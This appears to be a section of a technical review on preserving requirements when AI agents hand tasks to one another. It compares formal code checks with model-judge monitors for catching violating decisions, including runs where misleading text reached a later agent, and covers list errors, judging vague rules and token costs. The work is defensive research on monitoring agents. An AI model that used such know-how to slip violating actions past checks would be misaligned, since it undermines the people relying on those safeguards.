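If someone writes a requirement as a formal condition, ordinary code can test it. In the refund task, software could inspect the proposed actions before carrying them out and require that

$$\text{amount}(r) < 50 \text{ for every refund } r, \qquad t_{\text{approval}} < t_{\text{email}} \text{ for every customer email}.$$

This works even if the handoff has lost the rule, because the conditions come from the source. It protects the final action but doesn't repair the handoff for later readers.

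*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 48 invented business requests. Each had two mandatory requirements, mixed with preferences, background remarks and a withdrawn rule. For example, one requirement was that a vendor's VPN access must be off if a security review is on. One agent listed each requirement as an exact quote with a formal condition, two more proposed settings, and a fourth combined the proposals into a decision. Code then checked the decision against the conditions. If it violated any, the fourth agent got one chance to fix it, and the system refused to act if the check failed again.

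A model checker read the same lists and decisions without influencing the result. In runs where misleading text had also reached a later agent, Qwen3-8B's first attempts included 61 decisions that violated a requirement. Code caught 48 of them (78.7%), and the model checker caught 36 (59.0%).

Chen and colleagues report only the difference between the false alarm rates of the code and the model checker. On 28 decisions that met every requirement, the code's rate was 42.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 14 to 71), which means it wrongly flagged 12 fewer decisions. The model checker must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 12 of the 28, and the code at most 16.

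The model checker in these runs was Qwen3-8B itself, a small model with one fixed prompt. Code had a much smaller advantage with other models, although they made few violating decisions to compare. Code and the model checker caught the same number of gpt-oss-20b's four violating decisions, and code caught two more of Gemma 4 12B's 11. The false alarms from code and the model checker differed by at most one in 24.

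The researchers then replaced Qwen3-8B's lists with correct ones, and no violation got through in 240 runs. With the model's own lists, 11.2% of runs had ended in a violation. The design largely guarantees the new result, because code that enforces exactly the right conditions can't approve a decision that breaks one. The comparison is still useful because it shows that errors in the lists caused all the violations that had got past the code.

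The next table shows how tasks ended when nothing interfered with the agents:

| Model and check | Correct decision | Violation carried out | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, model checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, code with correct lists | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no check | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
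| gpt-oss-20b, model checker | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, code | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, no check | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, model checker | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, code | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, code prevented most violations, mainly by stopping the system from acting. The two more reliable models usually followed the requirements when they passed them on as ordinary sentences. Code made their results worse because they had to translate each sentence into a formal condition, and the software then enforced their mistakes. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list.

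### Errors in the list

Qwen3-8B's lists captured 85.1% of the requirements correctly. If a check catches 95% of losses among listed requirements, the whole process catches about 81% of all losses (0.85 × 0.95). A list is also less likely to be complete when there are more requirements. If each of six requirements has an independent 85% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing all six is 0.85⁶, or about 38%.

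The most common error was listing a preference as mandatory, which accounted for 54 of the 139 items that passed the initial checks. This can make a task impossible. In one request, the preferences were to have administrator access on and the security review off, but the review was mandatory whenever administrator access was on. If both preferences are listed as mandatory, no decision can meet every requirement.

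Requiring exact quotes didn't prevent such errors. Of 149 items, the software rejected three for inexact quotes and seven for invalid conditions, but a correct quote can still come with the wrong condition. Chen and colleagues therefore tried stricter rules. Every quote had to contain a word of obligation, such as "must", "only" or "never", and every sentence in the request with such a word had to appear in the list. When a list failed, the system refused the request. The researchers applied these rules to recorded runs, so they knew how each harmless request would otherwise have ended:

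| Model | Harmless requests refused | Would have ended in a violation | Would have ended without a decision | Would have ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 48 (45.8%) | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Only 5 of the 34 refusals blocked a correct decision, so the rules were more selective than the refusal rates suggest. But the requests all followed a few sentence patterns, and the researchers drew some of the rules' word lists from the same patterns. The rules could fail on other requests, such as the refund instruction "Refund every order under $50 in the March batch", which contains none of the words of obligation. They would reject a list that marked this instruction as mandatory, and would not detect its omission.

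Long sources also require choosing what to keep. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read the documents for legal reviews and listed what a good review must cover. On four test tasks, the full pool of candidate items contained 87.6% of the items senior experts had listed. When software kept only the 60 highest-ranked candidates, coverage fell to 34.9%, although a different choice of 60 could have kept it at 87.6%.

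The ranking favoured candidates with close neighbours in embedding space, meaning requirements the model had written many times in similar words. A rule that appears only once, like the one about Dana's approval, could easily rank near the bottom. Searching the documents in new ways, such as by contract clause or by named party, raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more candidates in the same way added at most 1.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also decided which items matched, and no person checked its decisions.

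Models have particular trouble with requirements that a request only implies. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers using a list of requirements. The judges were 27 points less accurate with lists written by models than with lists written by human experts. In one example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even though the request doesn't mention them. Most constraints in a handoff are more explicit, so the gap is probably smaller there, but the refund instruction's second requirement is only implied, like the rest breaks.

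Reading one message at a time may help, as it did with the separate constraint list in the compaction study. If a short list restricts irreversible actions, the sender or a person could also confirm the items before the agents start work.

### Tone, discretion and other vague requirements

Some requirements have no obvious formal condition. Code can check that Dana approved an email before the agent sent it, but not that the email is tactful. Checking a handoff is easier, because a judge can decide whether "be tactful with customers who complained" reached the receiver without deciding what counts as tactful.

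Judging whether the receiver complied is harder, but not equally hard for every vague requirement. Pan and colleagues measured the accuracy of four judges by type of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Staying in an assigned role | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Conditions ("if", "unless") | 78.0% | 84.8% | 71.8% | 80.9% |
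| All types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Three of the four judges scored above their average on tone, and three scored below it on assigned roles. The reference labels were those that other models agreed on, and they matched people's labels on 85% of a sample. High accuracy on tone may therefore be partly due to models labeling tone similarly.

Comparisons with human experts are less encouraging. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, model judges agreed with the experts' majority 78–84% of the time on which research plan better addressed the stated requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their requirements because they were too ambiguous or impossible to verify, so their high accuracy figures don't cover the vaguest requirements.

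*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes combining the methods. A team writes numbered rules for an agent, checks them with code where it can, and uses a model judge for the rest. The judge can answer pass, fail or indeterminate. The team counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure for safety rules and reports it separately for quality rules. For the refund agent, an indeterminate verdict on Dana's approval would block the email, but one on tone would not. Song gives worked examples but no measured error rates.

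Rewriting a vague rule to make it checkable can change its meaning. A developer might replace "use discretion about refunds" with a $50 limit, which code can enforce. But the sender may have wanted the agent to make exceptions, and a handoff that preserved the new limit would still lose that intent.

### The cost per handoff

In Chen and colleagues' undisturbed Qwen3-8B runs, a task took about 8,500 tokens without a check, 10,400 with a code check and 13,000 with a model checker. The code evaluates the conditions in microseconds, and the extra tokens in those runs came from longer lists in the agents' prompts and from attempts to repair flagged decisions.

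With separate questions to a judge, the cost depends on what the judge rereads. Once the list exists, it needs only the handoff and one requirement at a time. If the source has *S* tokens, the handoff *H*, each question *q*, and the judge votes *v* times on each of *n* requirements, the input is roughly

$$S + vn(H + q).$$

For a 100,000-token session, a 2,000-token summary and 20 questions of 100 tokens each, checking takes 142,000 tokens with one vote per question and 226,000 with three. Putting all 20 questions in one call reduces the one-vote total to 104,000. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of voting came within three to five votes.

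Making the list uses more tokens than any other step in this example, but a team can reuse it. If a lead agent briefs ten subagents from the same source, checking each brief after the first takes at most 42,000 tokens with one vote per question, and fewer if a subagent needs only some of the requirements.
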